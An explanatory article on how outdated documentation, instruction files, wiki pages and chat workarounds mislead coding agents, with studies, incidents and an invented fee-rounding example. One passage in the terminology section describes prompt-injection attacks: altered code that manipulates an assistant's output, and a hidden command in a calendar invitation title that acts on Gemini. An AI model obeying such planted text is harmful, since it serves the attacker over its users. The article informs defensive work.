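# Non-malicious context poisoning of coding agents by outdated documentation and informal sources

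## What is non-malicious context poisoning?

Non-malicious context poisoning occurs when an AI coding agent makes mistakes because its context contains wrong or outdated text that nobody put there to do harm. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Its context is all the text the model receives as input when it chooses its next step. People wrote much of that text for other people, including setup guides, code comments, wiki pages and messages to colleagues, and some of it stopped being true when the software changed. Such text can also mislead a person through an AI tool's advice. For example, an engineer at Amazon followed inaccurate advice that, according to Amazon, an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

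### What the agent has before it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the prompt grows in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a developer's own machine. The program sends a prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory or printing a file. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends it back, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The next request in the same conversation includes the earlier messages and calls, until the history exceeds a set length and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A wrong sentence that the agent read early on can therefore still be in the prompt when it writes the code much later.

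*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that go into a model when it produces output. A coding agent's context includes the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, and definitions of the available tools. Instruction files, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, load at the start of every session. The user's request follows, but the bulk of a long session is tool output, which is whatever the agent receives by opening a file, running a command or querying a search service. A search service adds retrieval, the automatic selection of passages from a larger collection. Some text also loads without anyone asking for it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rules for one part of a codebase load automatically when the agent opens a matching file.

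Most of the controlled experiments on misleading text have used instruction files, and evidence on wikis and chat threads is thinner. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes instruction files that cover conventions, architecture, build commands and testing practices. A CLAUDE.md might give the path of the authentication code or name the project's main API client. Claude Code loads this file and notes the agent wrote from a user's earlier corrections, whether or not their contents are still true. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats both "as context, not enforced configuration".

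Codex attaches a role to each item in the prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). Models learn in training to rank instructions by such roles, an ordering that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. A role doesn't show whether a text is current or who vouches for it. That information is part of the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it, when, for which version and with what authority. Provenance tends to be lost when text is added to the prompt. *XOXO* (2025), a security paper based partly on the network traffic of leading coding assistants, reports that the assistants gathered snippets from a repository and passed them to the model as flat strings, "with no author-origin differentiation". Products have changed since early 2025, but a file that an agent prints to its terminal still reaches the model as plain text.

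### Binding text and helpful text

Provenance matters because organisations do not give all their documents the same standing. An authoritative specification is the document or contract that the organisation treats as binding on how the software must behave. An informal source is text written to help colleagues but never approved as binding, such as a chat thread, a ticket comment or a note about a workaround.

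The difference depends on a decision that people made, which is hard to tell from how the page looks. For example, *Document-Driven Development*, a guide from one software project, requires the team to write the documentation first, have a human review and approve the design, and then make the code match the documentation exactly. Under that rule, any mismatch between the two is a bug in the code. In a project where developers write the code first and document it afterwards, a mismatch more likely means that the documentation is out of date. An agent that sees only the documentation and the code can't tell which kind of project it is in unless some other text states the rule.

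Instruction files fall between the two. Maintainers write them as orders to the agent, but many of their lines only describe the code, such as where the tests are or what a function is called. If such a description is wrong, the agent has no reason to rely on it just because it appears in an instruction file.

### Four ways a text can mislead without malice

The most familiar case is text that was once correct. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from pyflow, a framework for static code analysis. Its AGENTS.md lists `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The command was valid until July 2026, when the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The maintainers have edited the instruction file twice since then without changing that line. Such a line is a stale instruction, meaning one that was correct when written, became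 wrong because of a later change, and still appears as current guidance. Treude and Baltes explain why these lines survive. Compilers and automated tests exercise code constantly, so they expose broken references in it quickly, while documentation depends on someone remembering to update it.

Other text was wrong when it was written. *Context Poisoning*, a page in the documentation of the coding agent Roo Code, lists "incorrect, or ambiguous" code comments as a cause alongside outdated ones. Such errors are harder to detect automatically. The checker that Treude and Baltes ran on instruction files looks for names that existed in the code when the file first appeared and have since vanished. It discards names missing at both dates as noise, so it will not find a function name that a developer misremembered when creating the file.

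A text can also be accurate and still mislead because it belongs to another version or another service. In one example from Elastic's *How to defend your RAG system from context poisoning*, a user asks how to configure OAuth, a login standard, and the search returns instructions for versions 9.x, 7.x and 6.x of Elastic's own product with nearly equal relevance scores (24.5, 23.8 and 22.9). Each is presumably right for its own version. Elastic sells search software and built the example to demonstrate a filter, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it happens. In another example, a user asks how to create custom users on Elastic's serverless product, which doesn't have that feature, but the same collection contains instructions for other kinds of deployment. Those instructions are accurate, so rewriting them wouldn't help. They need a label, visible to the model, that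 identifies the deployment they apply to.

Temporary workarounds can also poison context when the documentation doesn't say when they end. *Context Poisoning*, a companion guide to *Document-Driven Development*, describes a case where documentation that recommended a new command, `init`, over the old `setup` added "For now, both work." The AI tool implemented both commands, which left the project with extra code to maintain. Because "for now" had no date, a reader a year later could not know whether it still applied. Outdated workarounds can also be harder to notice than stale paths, which eventually cause an error, because a shortcut meant to last a week may keep working without errors for years.

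The boundaries between the four cases are not sharp. Instructions for version 7, for example, are stale only for teams that have upgraded. The distinctions still matter because a date stamp would help with an expired workaround but not with a comment that was wrong from the start.

### Where the terms come from

"Context poisoning" has had at least two meanings since 2025. In security research, it means planted text. *XOXO* (March 2025) uses the term for an attack in which someone alters code that an assistant will gather automatically, without changing what the code does, to manipulate what the assistant writes. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) applies it to a hidden command in the title of a calendar invitation, which takes effect when the victim asks Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) discusses "Memory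 & Context Poisoning", an entry in the security organisation's list of ten leading risks for AI agents. There, the concern is untrusted input that an agent carries into later work.

All of these are forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions or manipulated content in text that the model will read. Non-malicious context poisoning involves no attacker. The text comes from someone whom colleagues trust and contains no suspicious wording for a filter to catch.

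The other meaning concerns a model's own mistakes and comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers an agent that played Pokémon while keeping a running list of goals. When a hallucination, something the model had made up, got onto the list, the agent would pursue goals it could not reach. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, credited the Google team with calling this "context poisoning". Five days later, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025), better known as *How Long Contexts Fail*, Breunig defined the term more generally as a hallucination "or other error" that enters the context and that the model then refers to again and again. An outdated wiki page fits under "other error", though the Pokémon agent had made up its errors itself.

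Breunig also listed three related failures. In distraction, a long history leads the model to neglect what it learned in training. In confusion, superfluous material degrades the answer. In clash, parts of the context contradict each other. His evidence for clash is an experiment by a Microsoft and Salesforce team, which split benchmark prompts across several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 98.1 to 64.1. The models, which are now old, guessed before they had all the facts, and their wrong guesses stayed in the conversation and influenced the final answer. This seems to fit his definition of poisoning at least as well as his definition of clash, so the categories probably overlap.

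Makers of coding tools later widened the term to include outdated documentation. IBM's *Context poisoning*, from the manual for its coding agent Bob, describes wrong or irrelevant information that enters the context window and stays there. Its causes include the agent's own false statements and "stale or wrong repo text", such as outdated comments and README fragments. Elastic includes outdated information in its definition and treats malicious injection as one of five causes. Winks (2026), in *Context Poisoning*, a page from a data-governance vendor, uses the phrase "accidental context poisoning", which is about as close as existing usage comes to "non-malicious context poisoning". These product pages show how practitioners use the term, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs.

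Grouping the model's errors with the organisation's hides the fact that starting a fresh session removes only the model's. IBM and Roo Code both recommend a fresh session, which clears the bad conversation, including any false statement the agent invented. But by IBM's description, a new task keeps the rules and project files on disk, so a stale line in AGENTS.md loads again.

"Context rot" is also used inconsistently. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, credits the term to a Hacker News commenter, Workaccount2, who used it on 18 June 2025 to mean the decline in a model's output as its context fills with distractions and dead ends. The comment opens with "They poison their own context", so the two terms overlapped from the start. Later that month, in *How to Fix Your Context*, Willison classed all four of Breunig's failures, including poisoning, as context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot*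 then tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks.

Treude and Baltes use "context rot" to mean the gradual drift of instruction files away from the code they describe, and acknowledge the older meaning in a footnote. Their kind of rot can affect a file of only ten lines, whereas Chroma's affects long inputs, even when every sentence in them is true. Mehtiyev and colleagues prefer the narrower term "stale instruction". They classify it as documentation debt, an older software engineering term for neglected documentation that keeps causing problems for everyone who works from it until somebody fixes it.

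### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a company has an authoritative payment specification, now at version 3. It sets a fee of 2.5% on each payment, rounded to the nearest cent, with exact halves rounded to the even cent. A wiki page from version 2 gives a different rule, to round halves up. In a chat thread, a colleague once wrote "just round up for now". A coding agent has to write the function that computes the fee.

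| Payment | 2.5% before rounding | Specification, version 3 | Wiki page, version 2 | Chat thread, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2.5 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| $1.40 | 3.5 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| $1.70 | 4.25 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents | 5 cents |

The wiki page is outdated, and the chat message describes a temporary workaround without giving its time limit. The wiki rule gives a wrong fee for one payment amount in every 80 (20 cents, $1.00, $1.80 and so on), always one cent too high. It can differ from the specification only when the fee includes exactly half a cent, which happens when the payment, in cents, is 20 more than a multiple of 40. In every second one of those cases, the specification also rounds up, because the upper cent is even. The colleague who wrote the chat message may have meant "round up" to cover every fraction of a cent,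 which would make the rule wrong for 39 amounts in every 80, or only exact halves, which would make it the same as the wiki rule.

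## How common is outdated guidance, and what harm is on record?

Many projects have outdated references in their instruction files, but most references in those files still match the code. In June 2026, Treude and Baltes reported that a checker flagged at least one stale reference in 82 of 356 public repositories (23.0%). It flagged only 230 of the 18,048 references it could verify (1.27%). There is less evidence of harm, and it comes mainly from an incident at Amazon and two mistakes in one developer's project.

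### Checking names against the code

Treude and Baltes used DOCER, an existing checker for README files and GitHub wikis, without changing its rules. They drew the 356 repositories at random from a dataset of public projects that have instruction files, and checked 612 files in them.

For each file, DOCER collects every string in the current text that looks like the name of a code element, such as a function, a constant or a file path. It then searches for each name in two versions of the source code, the one from when the instruction file was first committed and the latest one. A name found only in the earlier version counts as stale. Of 29,454 candidate names, 18,048 appeared in the earlier version.

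One stale reference was to `runDAGs`, a function in the dagu project that developers had apparently renamed while rewriting the user interface. In mistral.rs, the AGENTS.md file pointed to a conversion script that was no longer in the repository. Affected projects had a median of one stale reference and a maximum of 20.

False alarms push the 23% figure up. DOCER's broad search patterns also match ordinary English words that appeared in the source at some point. One of the two authors inspected 50 flagged names by hand and judged 32 to be genuine, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. At that rate, about 147 of the 230 flags would be genuine, or 0.8% of the references. The repository count would fall less, because a repository drops out only if all its flags are wrong, but at least half of the 82 repositories had just one flag. If 36% of those single flags are not genuine, roughly 15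 repositories drop out, and the share falls to about 19%. These corrections are rough because the inspected sample is small and only one person judged it.

Other features of the method lower the figure. If developers add code after the instruction file's first commit, mention it in a later edit to the file and then remove the code, DOCER misses the outdated mention. It also looks only for names, so it would not detect that a team has dropped a convention. It would miss the outdated rounding rule in the payment example because the rule doesn't name any code. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23% as a sign that the check is feasible, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

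A cruder check gives much higher numbers. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub on 18 October 2026 and found 367 instruction files, of which 269 named at least one path. In the median file, 22% of the paths did not exist in the repository. That share depends heavily on what counts as a path. Gholinejad later excluded strings such as a bare `.ts` and folders that projects don't normally store, and the median fell to 18%. It fell to 9.5% when file names without a slash were also excluded. Even then, 61% of the files that still named a path had at least one that did not exist.

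Unlike DOCER, this check doesn't establish whether the path ever existed. A path can fail because the build creates the file later, the file is in another repository or nobody has written it yet. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, although they also cover different projects and calculate their rates differently. Gholinejad uses the result to motivate his tool for managing project documentation, but he reports no measured effect of the tool. He has released the data and scripts.

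A low rate per reference can still add up over a task. In a simple model from the same paper, each piece of project knowledge is outdated with probability *s*, independently of the others, and a change relies on *k* pieces. The chance that at least one of them is outdated is then

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With Treude and Baltes's 1.27% for *s*, the formula gives about a 6% chance of at least one stale reference for a change that relies on five references, and 23% for one that relies on twenty. The formula assumes that references go stale independently, which is doubtful. The 356 repositories averaged about 51 verified references each. If every repository had that many, the formula would predict at least one stale reference in nearly half of them, but DOCER flagged 23%. Some of the difference arises because some repositories have far more references than others, and some probably because stale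 references cluster in neglected files. An outdated reference may also cause no mistake, since the task may not involve it.

Some projects give agents different guidance in different files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of sections. The sections in each pair covered the same topic and came from the same repository, but from different types of instruction file. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, an agent working on Dawarich, an app for recording location history, would check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier if it followed one file and with a different tool, Biome, if it followed another.

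A difference like this could mean that someone updated one file and forgot the other, but it could also be deliberate, since half of the 386 pairs came from files that apply to different directories or components. The researchers classed none of the pairs as outright contradictory. Many projects avoid the problem by keeping the text in one place. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories and found 2,388 with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Only 598 of them kept separate content in the two files. In most of the others, CLAUDE.md just pointed to AGENTS.md.

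### Files that nobody has edited

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in their sample never changed after the first commit. These include tool settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents as well as instruction files. The researchers collected 441 private repositories from 27 companies, but only 217 of those repositories contain any such file. They followed the files from January 2025 to February 2026.

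An agent configuration file that has never been modified may be new rather than stale. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58.45% of 6,145 such files had exactly one commit, but 66.5% of the files were less than six months old. The paper also reports that the median agent file had one commit, while the median GitHub Actions workflow (a script that runs a project's automated checks) had seven. But workflows are also much older on average. Among files created since the start of 2024, the gap was much smaller, with medians of 0.75 commits per month for workflows and 0.4 for agent files.

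A file can also stay correct because nothing it describes has changed. A rule against committing passwords may hold for the life of a project. Some files, such as the 35 in Gholinejad's sample, are only links to another file and don't need editing when that file changes.

Gholinejad found that files left unedited through more commits to the project did not have a larger share of broken paths. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.15), and it was close to zero (0.03) when he grouped the files by repository. This doesn't show that neglect is harmless, because projects differ in many other ways, but it does mean that a file's last edit date is a poor substitute for checking what the file says.

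The share of unedited files also varies widely between studies:

| Study | Files counted | Share with no edit after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of several kinds in private company repositories | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Agent configuration files, mostly for Claude | 58.5% |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, taken together, in active repositories with at least 1,000 stars | 18.2% |

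Popular projects may have more people who notice errors, and Zarzycki also counts two files as one set, so an edit to either counts as a change to the set. He contrasts his result with an earlier study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, in which half of the AGENTS.md files had never changed. *Agent READMEs*, a study of 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, describes the files as evolving like configuration code, with frequent small additions. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of 448 files had only one recorded modification, but they warn that infrequent edits don't show that a file is outdated.

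A frequently edited file can be outdated too. The maintainers of pyflow edited their AGENTS.md twice without correcting its outdated test command. This may be common, because maintainers mostly add text. Shanto and colleagues counted 959 new headings about building, running or installing the software and 239 deleted ones, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 of their topic categories. The typical update to an AGENTS.md file removed no lines, so an old instruction can easily remain as the file grows.

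### How long a wrong line stays in place

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tests how agents respond to such files and traces three examples of outdated guidance in two large, active projects. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For 13 days afterward, a skill file (a how-to guide for agents) still described the dashboard as using React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns. In OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI, an instruction to update a document that developers had already deleted remained in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days.

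The maintainers eventually corrected all three files, so the delays are examples of how long a repair can take and don't cover lines that nobody has repaired. Xu and Wu don't report that either of these lines led to faulty code. Still, a project with many contributors may start a large number of agent sessions in 13 days, and each session that loads the file begins with the same mistake.

All these figures come from files stored alongside the code, mostly in public repositories. A company's wiki and chat archive are much harder for outsiders to study. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that teams also keep guidance in wikis, onboarding material and review checklists, none of which their method can detect. The percentages for instruction files don't carry over to those sources, or to public ones such as answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It seems plausible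 that wikis become outdated more often than instruction files, though these studies neither confirm nor rule that out. A developer who renames a function can find the old name in AGENTS.md by searching the repository, but that search won't cover a wiki page, which is in another system and may belong to another team.

### From outdated text to damage

An outdated line of guidance may do no harm. Gholinejad states that his measurement doesn't show that broken paths mislead agents or cause defects. Treude and Baltes say it is an open question which kinds of outdated text affect what an AI assistant does.

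In one comparison, projects with AI configuration files seem to have fared better than those without, even though teams rarely update such files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed data on open-source projects that had started to use coding agents, with similar projects as controls. They focused on projects that had not used AI tools in their code editors before adopting agents. Among these, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by 24% and 14% respectively.

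This result might mean that a few pages of guidance help even if nobody maintains them. It could also arise because careful teams are more likely to write the files, or because they use better models. Timing is another problem, because only 3.8% of the projects with configuration files in this group had committed one before the month they started using agents. The researchers recorded only whether a project had such files, so a neglected file counted the same as a well-kept one. Even if a file helps on average, one wrong line about rounding can produce wrong fees.

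### The Amazon incident

The Amazon engineer who followed advice based on an outdated wiki was involved in an incident on the company's retail site. Amazon described the case in March 2026 in response to a *Financial Times* report, which it said had wrongly suggested that AI-written code caused several outages. Amazon said this was the only one of the recent incidents that involved AI tools.

Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the cause of this one was "unrelated to AI". It says the underlying problem was that its systems let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. It also says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

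Press reports give AI a larger role in the wider run of incidents. The Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the *Financial Times* and CNBC found in internal documents. Four severe incidents hit the retail site in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and product prices. A document prepared for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern that went back to the third quarter. According to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

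CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's online store, told staff in a note that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune that the meeting was a routine weekly review.

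The dispute is mostly about the wider pattern. Roytburg's account of the wiki relies on Amazon's statement, and neither identifies which of the incidents involved the outdated page. The Fortune headline links the advice to crashes of the retail site, but the article doesn't link it to the six-hour outage, so there is no basis here for blaming that outage on the wiki.

Whether the cause was "unrelated to AI" depends on which step counts as the cause. By Amazon's own account, an AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated wiki page, an engineer acted on the advice, and the company's systems failed to contain the error. Amazon focuses on the last step, which makes sense if the goal is to limit the damage from any mistake. But better advice might have prevented this one. Amazon also had a reason to play down AI's role because, according to the *Financial Times*, it had been pushing its engineers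 to adopt these tools.

A person took the action, so the incident doesn't show what a coding agent would have done with the same page. It's also unclear what sort of tool gave the advice, because Amazon refers to "an AI tool" in the statement on its website, while Roytburg quotes the company as saying "an agent". The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but the page might have shown a date or another sign of its age that was missing from the tool's answer.

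### Code written from an outdated specification

In a smaller case, agents themselves wrote code that relied on outdated documents. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation of about 108,000 lines of code, all of which Claude Code wrote under Vasilopoulos's direction. The work took 283 sessions over 70 days. He kept 34 documents that agents could look up as needed, most of them specifications that each covered one part of the system.

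On at least two occasions, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent refactors (reorganisations of existing code). In one case, the combat specification still mentioned data fields for character statistics that the project had replaced with a system that computed them. An agent followed the specification and routed the damage calculation through the deprecated code. The result looked syntactically correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos caught each problem in the session where it arose, but he had to diagnose both by hand.

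He calls outdated specifications the main way his system failed, even though he normally had the agent update a specification in the same session as the code and reviewed all the documents every two weeks. The documents were written for AI agents, and an agent kept them up to date at his direction, so careful formatting for machines did not prevent the problem.

The two occasions in 283 sessions include only the errors that the developer noticed. He was the only developer, so he was well placed to know what had recently changed. On a larger team, the person checking an agent's work may not know that a colleague replaced the old statistics fields a week earlier.

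These two accounts are too few to estimate how often outdated documents cause harm. Similar cases could easily leave no public trace, because a developer may correct the code in an ordinary bug fix that doesn't mention the document behind the error. Amazon published its explanation in response to press coverage. The short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

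## How does informal text reach the agent while the specification does not?

Informal text reaches a coding agent because people keep it where the agent already reads, such as the repository, or in a wiki or chat archive the agent can search. The specification may be in a system the agent can't open, or it may rank lower in search results than passages whose wording is closer to the question. Vendors' documentation explains how most of these routes work, but not how often wrong text reaches the agent.

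### Instruction files

Instruction files load automatically, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. Anthropic advises developers to add a line to CLAUDE.md when they type the same correction into chat that they typed last session. This saves effort, but it can also turn a passing remark into a standing instruction that nobody has checked against the specification.

Loading also removes some provenance. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments, which maintainers use for notes to each other, before it adds a CLAUDE.md to the context. If a maintainer writes "delete this rule after the March migration" in such a comment, the model receives the rule without the end date, unless the agent opens the file with its reading tool. Rule files can begin with a block of settings, but Claude Code reads only `paths`, which limits a rule to certain files, and removes the whole block before loading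 the rule. A team that adds an `expires` or `owner` line gets no error message, and the line never reaches the model.

A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, including a README, and those can import more, up to four steps deep. An imported setup guide written for new colleagues loads in every session alongside the project's rules.

The same loading rules can keep better text out of the agent's context. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. A developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes therefore stops the team's AGENTS.md from loading in their own sessions, unless they change a setting.

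When Claude Code compacts a long conversation to save space, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but instructions that the user gave only in conversation can disappear. If the user had pasted in the rounding clause from the payment specification, the session could lose that clause while reloading an old rounding rule from CLAUDE.md word for word.

### Comments and READMEs

When an agent opens a file to change a function, it also receives the comments around that function. Version control records who wrote each line and when, but the agent sees this only if it runs a separate command such as `git blame`. In the file itself, a comment from last week looks the same as one from 2019.

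*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares this with computer memory, where the hardware can mark a stored copy as invalid once the original changes. Facts in a repository have no such mark. A written migration rule and old code may contain different versions of the same fact, with nothing to show which is current.

A README's modification date applies to the whole file, so correcting a typo in the introduction makes a three-year-old installation section look recent.

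### Search through connectors

Agents reach wikis, tickets and chat through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside servers to offer data and tools to AI programs. Slack (2026) announced an MCP server for its chat service in February and lists the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor among its clients. An agent can use the server to search messages and files, filter them by date or author, and read whole threads. Slack suggests using it to "find past decisions". Such a search will also find decisions that the team later reversed, and the reversal may be in a different thread.

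These systems store dates, but the dates don't always reach the model in an easily usable form. Slack's overview mentions "metadata and content" without listing the fields. In an older search interface that Slack still documents, a sample result contains the channel, a code for the user, a link, the text and the timestamp `1508284197.000015`, a count of seconds that corresponds to 17 October 2017. A model can convert it, but the message's age isn't obvious from the text. That interface sorts results by relevance unless the program specifies sorting by time.

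Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes quoted and forwarded messages in Google Chat that keep the original sender's name and the time the original was last updated before being quoted. This preserves more provenance than pasting the words into a new message. The quoted text is still a snapshot, so a later correction to the original won't appear in it.

Atlassian makes the Confluence wiki and the Jira ticket tracker. Its *Supported tools* lists a search by meaning that covers both products and other connected apps, and agents normally see this tool as soon as they connect. The tools for a page's version history are in a second catalogue, which the agent has to search first. Users can give a Confluence page a status, but the documentation doesn't specify whether search results show the status or the date. An agent may therefore need extra steps to check whether a page is current, and may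 have no particular reason to take them.

MCP defines three optional annotations for a document: the intended audience, a priority from 0 to 1, and the time of the last change. It has none for approval, version or expiry. A company could use priority as a rough measure of authority, though the protocol defines it only as importance. How the annotations are used depends on the program that receives them, which might sort documents by date without showing the dates to the model.

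Even a complete record of sender and date wouldn't be enough to determine a text's authority. A message from the head of payments could be a decision, a suggestion or a guess, and colleagues who were in the conversation can usually tell which.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Agents also save notes for themselves, and these can become outdated like any other document. Claude Code's auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions, stores the user's corrections, along with deadlines and decisions that the agent can't work out from the code or its history. Leaving out what the agent could look up in the codebase avoids duplication, but it means that the notes mostly contain facts that the agent can't check against the code. If a deadline is postponed, for example, reading the code won't reveal that the note is outdated.

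Some provenance survives because Claude Code adds the time of the agent's last write to any note that begins with a settings block. Anthropic describes this timestamp as showing how current the fact is, which somewhat overstates its value. A decision could expire the day after the agent recorded it, and a small edit to the file would give the old decision a new date.

The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period. A rule can therefore outlast the conversation that would explain who asked for it and how long it was meant to apply. Each machine has its own notes, so correcting one on a developer's laptop doesn't correct it for colleagues.

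Shortening the notes can remove more detail. Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file in every session, and the agent opens detailed files only when it needs them. As the index nears its limit, Claude Code reminds the agent to keep one line per entry, move details elsewhere and drop stale entries. "Round fees up" could then remain in the index while "only until the March fix" moves to a file that the agent doesn't open. The agent might catch this if it is instructed to check saved notes before using them, but checking takes time.

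### Copying a decision into the repository

Copying what people learned in conversation into a file can be very useful. In the game project described earlier, Vasilopoulos spent several rounds correcting how a shop screen synchronized between players. The lessons then went into a 126-line document. Agents used it in about ten later sessions, and the next similar feature followed the right pattern at the first attempt. Another document, on how the game saves data, came up in 74 sessions, so an error in it could have misled an agent in any of them.

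A copy of the specification can quickly fall behind. In *Documents as Code*, johnmunntech retells a story from a friend's company, where the AI tools had no access to Confluence or Jira. The team wrote a product specification inside the repository for its agents, while product managers kept changing requirements in Confluence and Slack. An agent working on something unrelated rebuilt a feature that the company had removed the day before, and the feature went live before the product manager noticed. The story is second-hand and doesn't name the company, so it can only illustrate the problem.

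In that story, the chat and the wiki were up to date and the formal-looking file in the repository was wrong, so a rule that agents should always prefer repository files to chat would not have helped. The company needed to decide where changes to requirements become binding and make sure its agents could read them there.

The opposite happens when a workaround from chat turns into a rule. The following wording is invented and extends the payment example:

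| Where the text appears | Text | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat thread, 3 March | "The ledger rejects half cents until the fix on 14 March." "OK, just round up for now." | Nothing yet |
| Ticket comment, 4 March | "Round fees up for now, as agreed in chat." | The reason and the end date |
| Agent's saved note, 10 March | "Fees: round up." | "For now" and the reference to the chat |
| Instruction file, 2 April | "Always round fees up." | Any sign that this was a workaround |

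This can happen without carelessness, because each writer shortens a text whose background still seems obvious. The last version also best fits the usual advice to keep instruction files short and concrete. By 2 April the workaround has expired, but the rule is the newest of the four versions. If the specification dates from January, a search that puts the newest files first will rank the instruction file above it.

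The meaning has changed too. The chat was about half cents, but "Always round fees up" applies to every fraction of a cent, so it makes far more fees wrong.

### How a search ranks passages

In a search by meaning, the program first splits documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When the agent searches, the program turns the query into a vector as well. It then scores passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

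similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the vector for the query and *d* is the vector for a passage. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The program sorts the passages by score and gives the agent the top *k*.

The formula has no term for a passage's date, its author or whether anyone approved it. A date in the text may change the vector slightly, but later dates don't systematically raise the score. "Round halves up" and "round halves to the even cent" both concern rounding, so both can score highly for a question about it. In the Elastic example, instructions for three versions of one product received nearly equal scores for the same reason.

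Splitting documents into passages can make this worse. If a wiki page begins with "Replaced by version 3", only the first passage contains that warning, and the agent can receive a later passage without it. Keyword search, which Vasilopoulos used, compares words instead of vectors, but it doesn't measure how current or authoritative a document is either.

Chat may even rank higher than the specification in search results. A developer who wants to know how to round the fee will probably use the same everyday words as colleagues in a thread, while the specification may refer to "derived monetary amounts". This explanation is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

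Suppose a search in the payment example finds five passages. The similarity and authority values are invented, and the last column is 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × authority.

| Passage | Similarity | Authority | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.692 |
| Wiki page, version 2 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.708 |
| Copy of the wiki page | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
| Code comment based on the wiki | 0.77 | 0.3 | 0.676 |
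| Specification, version 3 | 0.74 | 1.0 | **0.792** |

If the program ranks passages by similarity alone and returns the top four (*k* = 4), the agent receives everything except the specification. All four passages recommend some form of rounding up, so they look like independent confirmation, although the copy and the comment both come from the wiki page. If the program had removed the copy, the specification would have taken fourth place.

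With the combined score, the specification comes first and the code comment drops out. The program has to calculate this score before it cuts the list to four, because reordering the remaining four can't bring back a passage it has already discarded. With these numbers, the specification enters the top four once authority's weight is just over 4%, and comes first once it exceeds 10%.

The bonus goes to every passage in the specification, even those that don't answer the question. A clause about refunds with a similarity of 0.65, for example, would score 0.72 and rank above the wiki page. Someone also has to assign the authority values and lower them when a document is replaced, or version 2 of the specification would keep its bonus after version 3 came out. The agent would still receive three informal passages along with the specification, and how a model weighs conflicting passages is a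 separate problem.

### When the specification is missing

A search like this returns the *k* closest passages even when none is the right one, unless the program sets a minimum score. The agent gets no sign that a better document exists. An empty result can be more useful. In Vasilopoulos's project, a search for documentation on how enemies drop items returned nothing, which showed that nobody had documented this. The session then began with writing the missing document from about ten source files.

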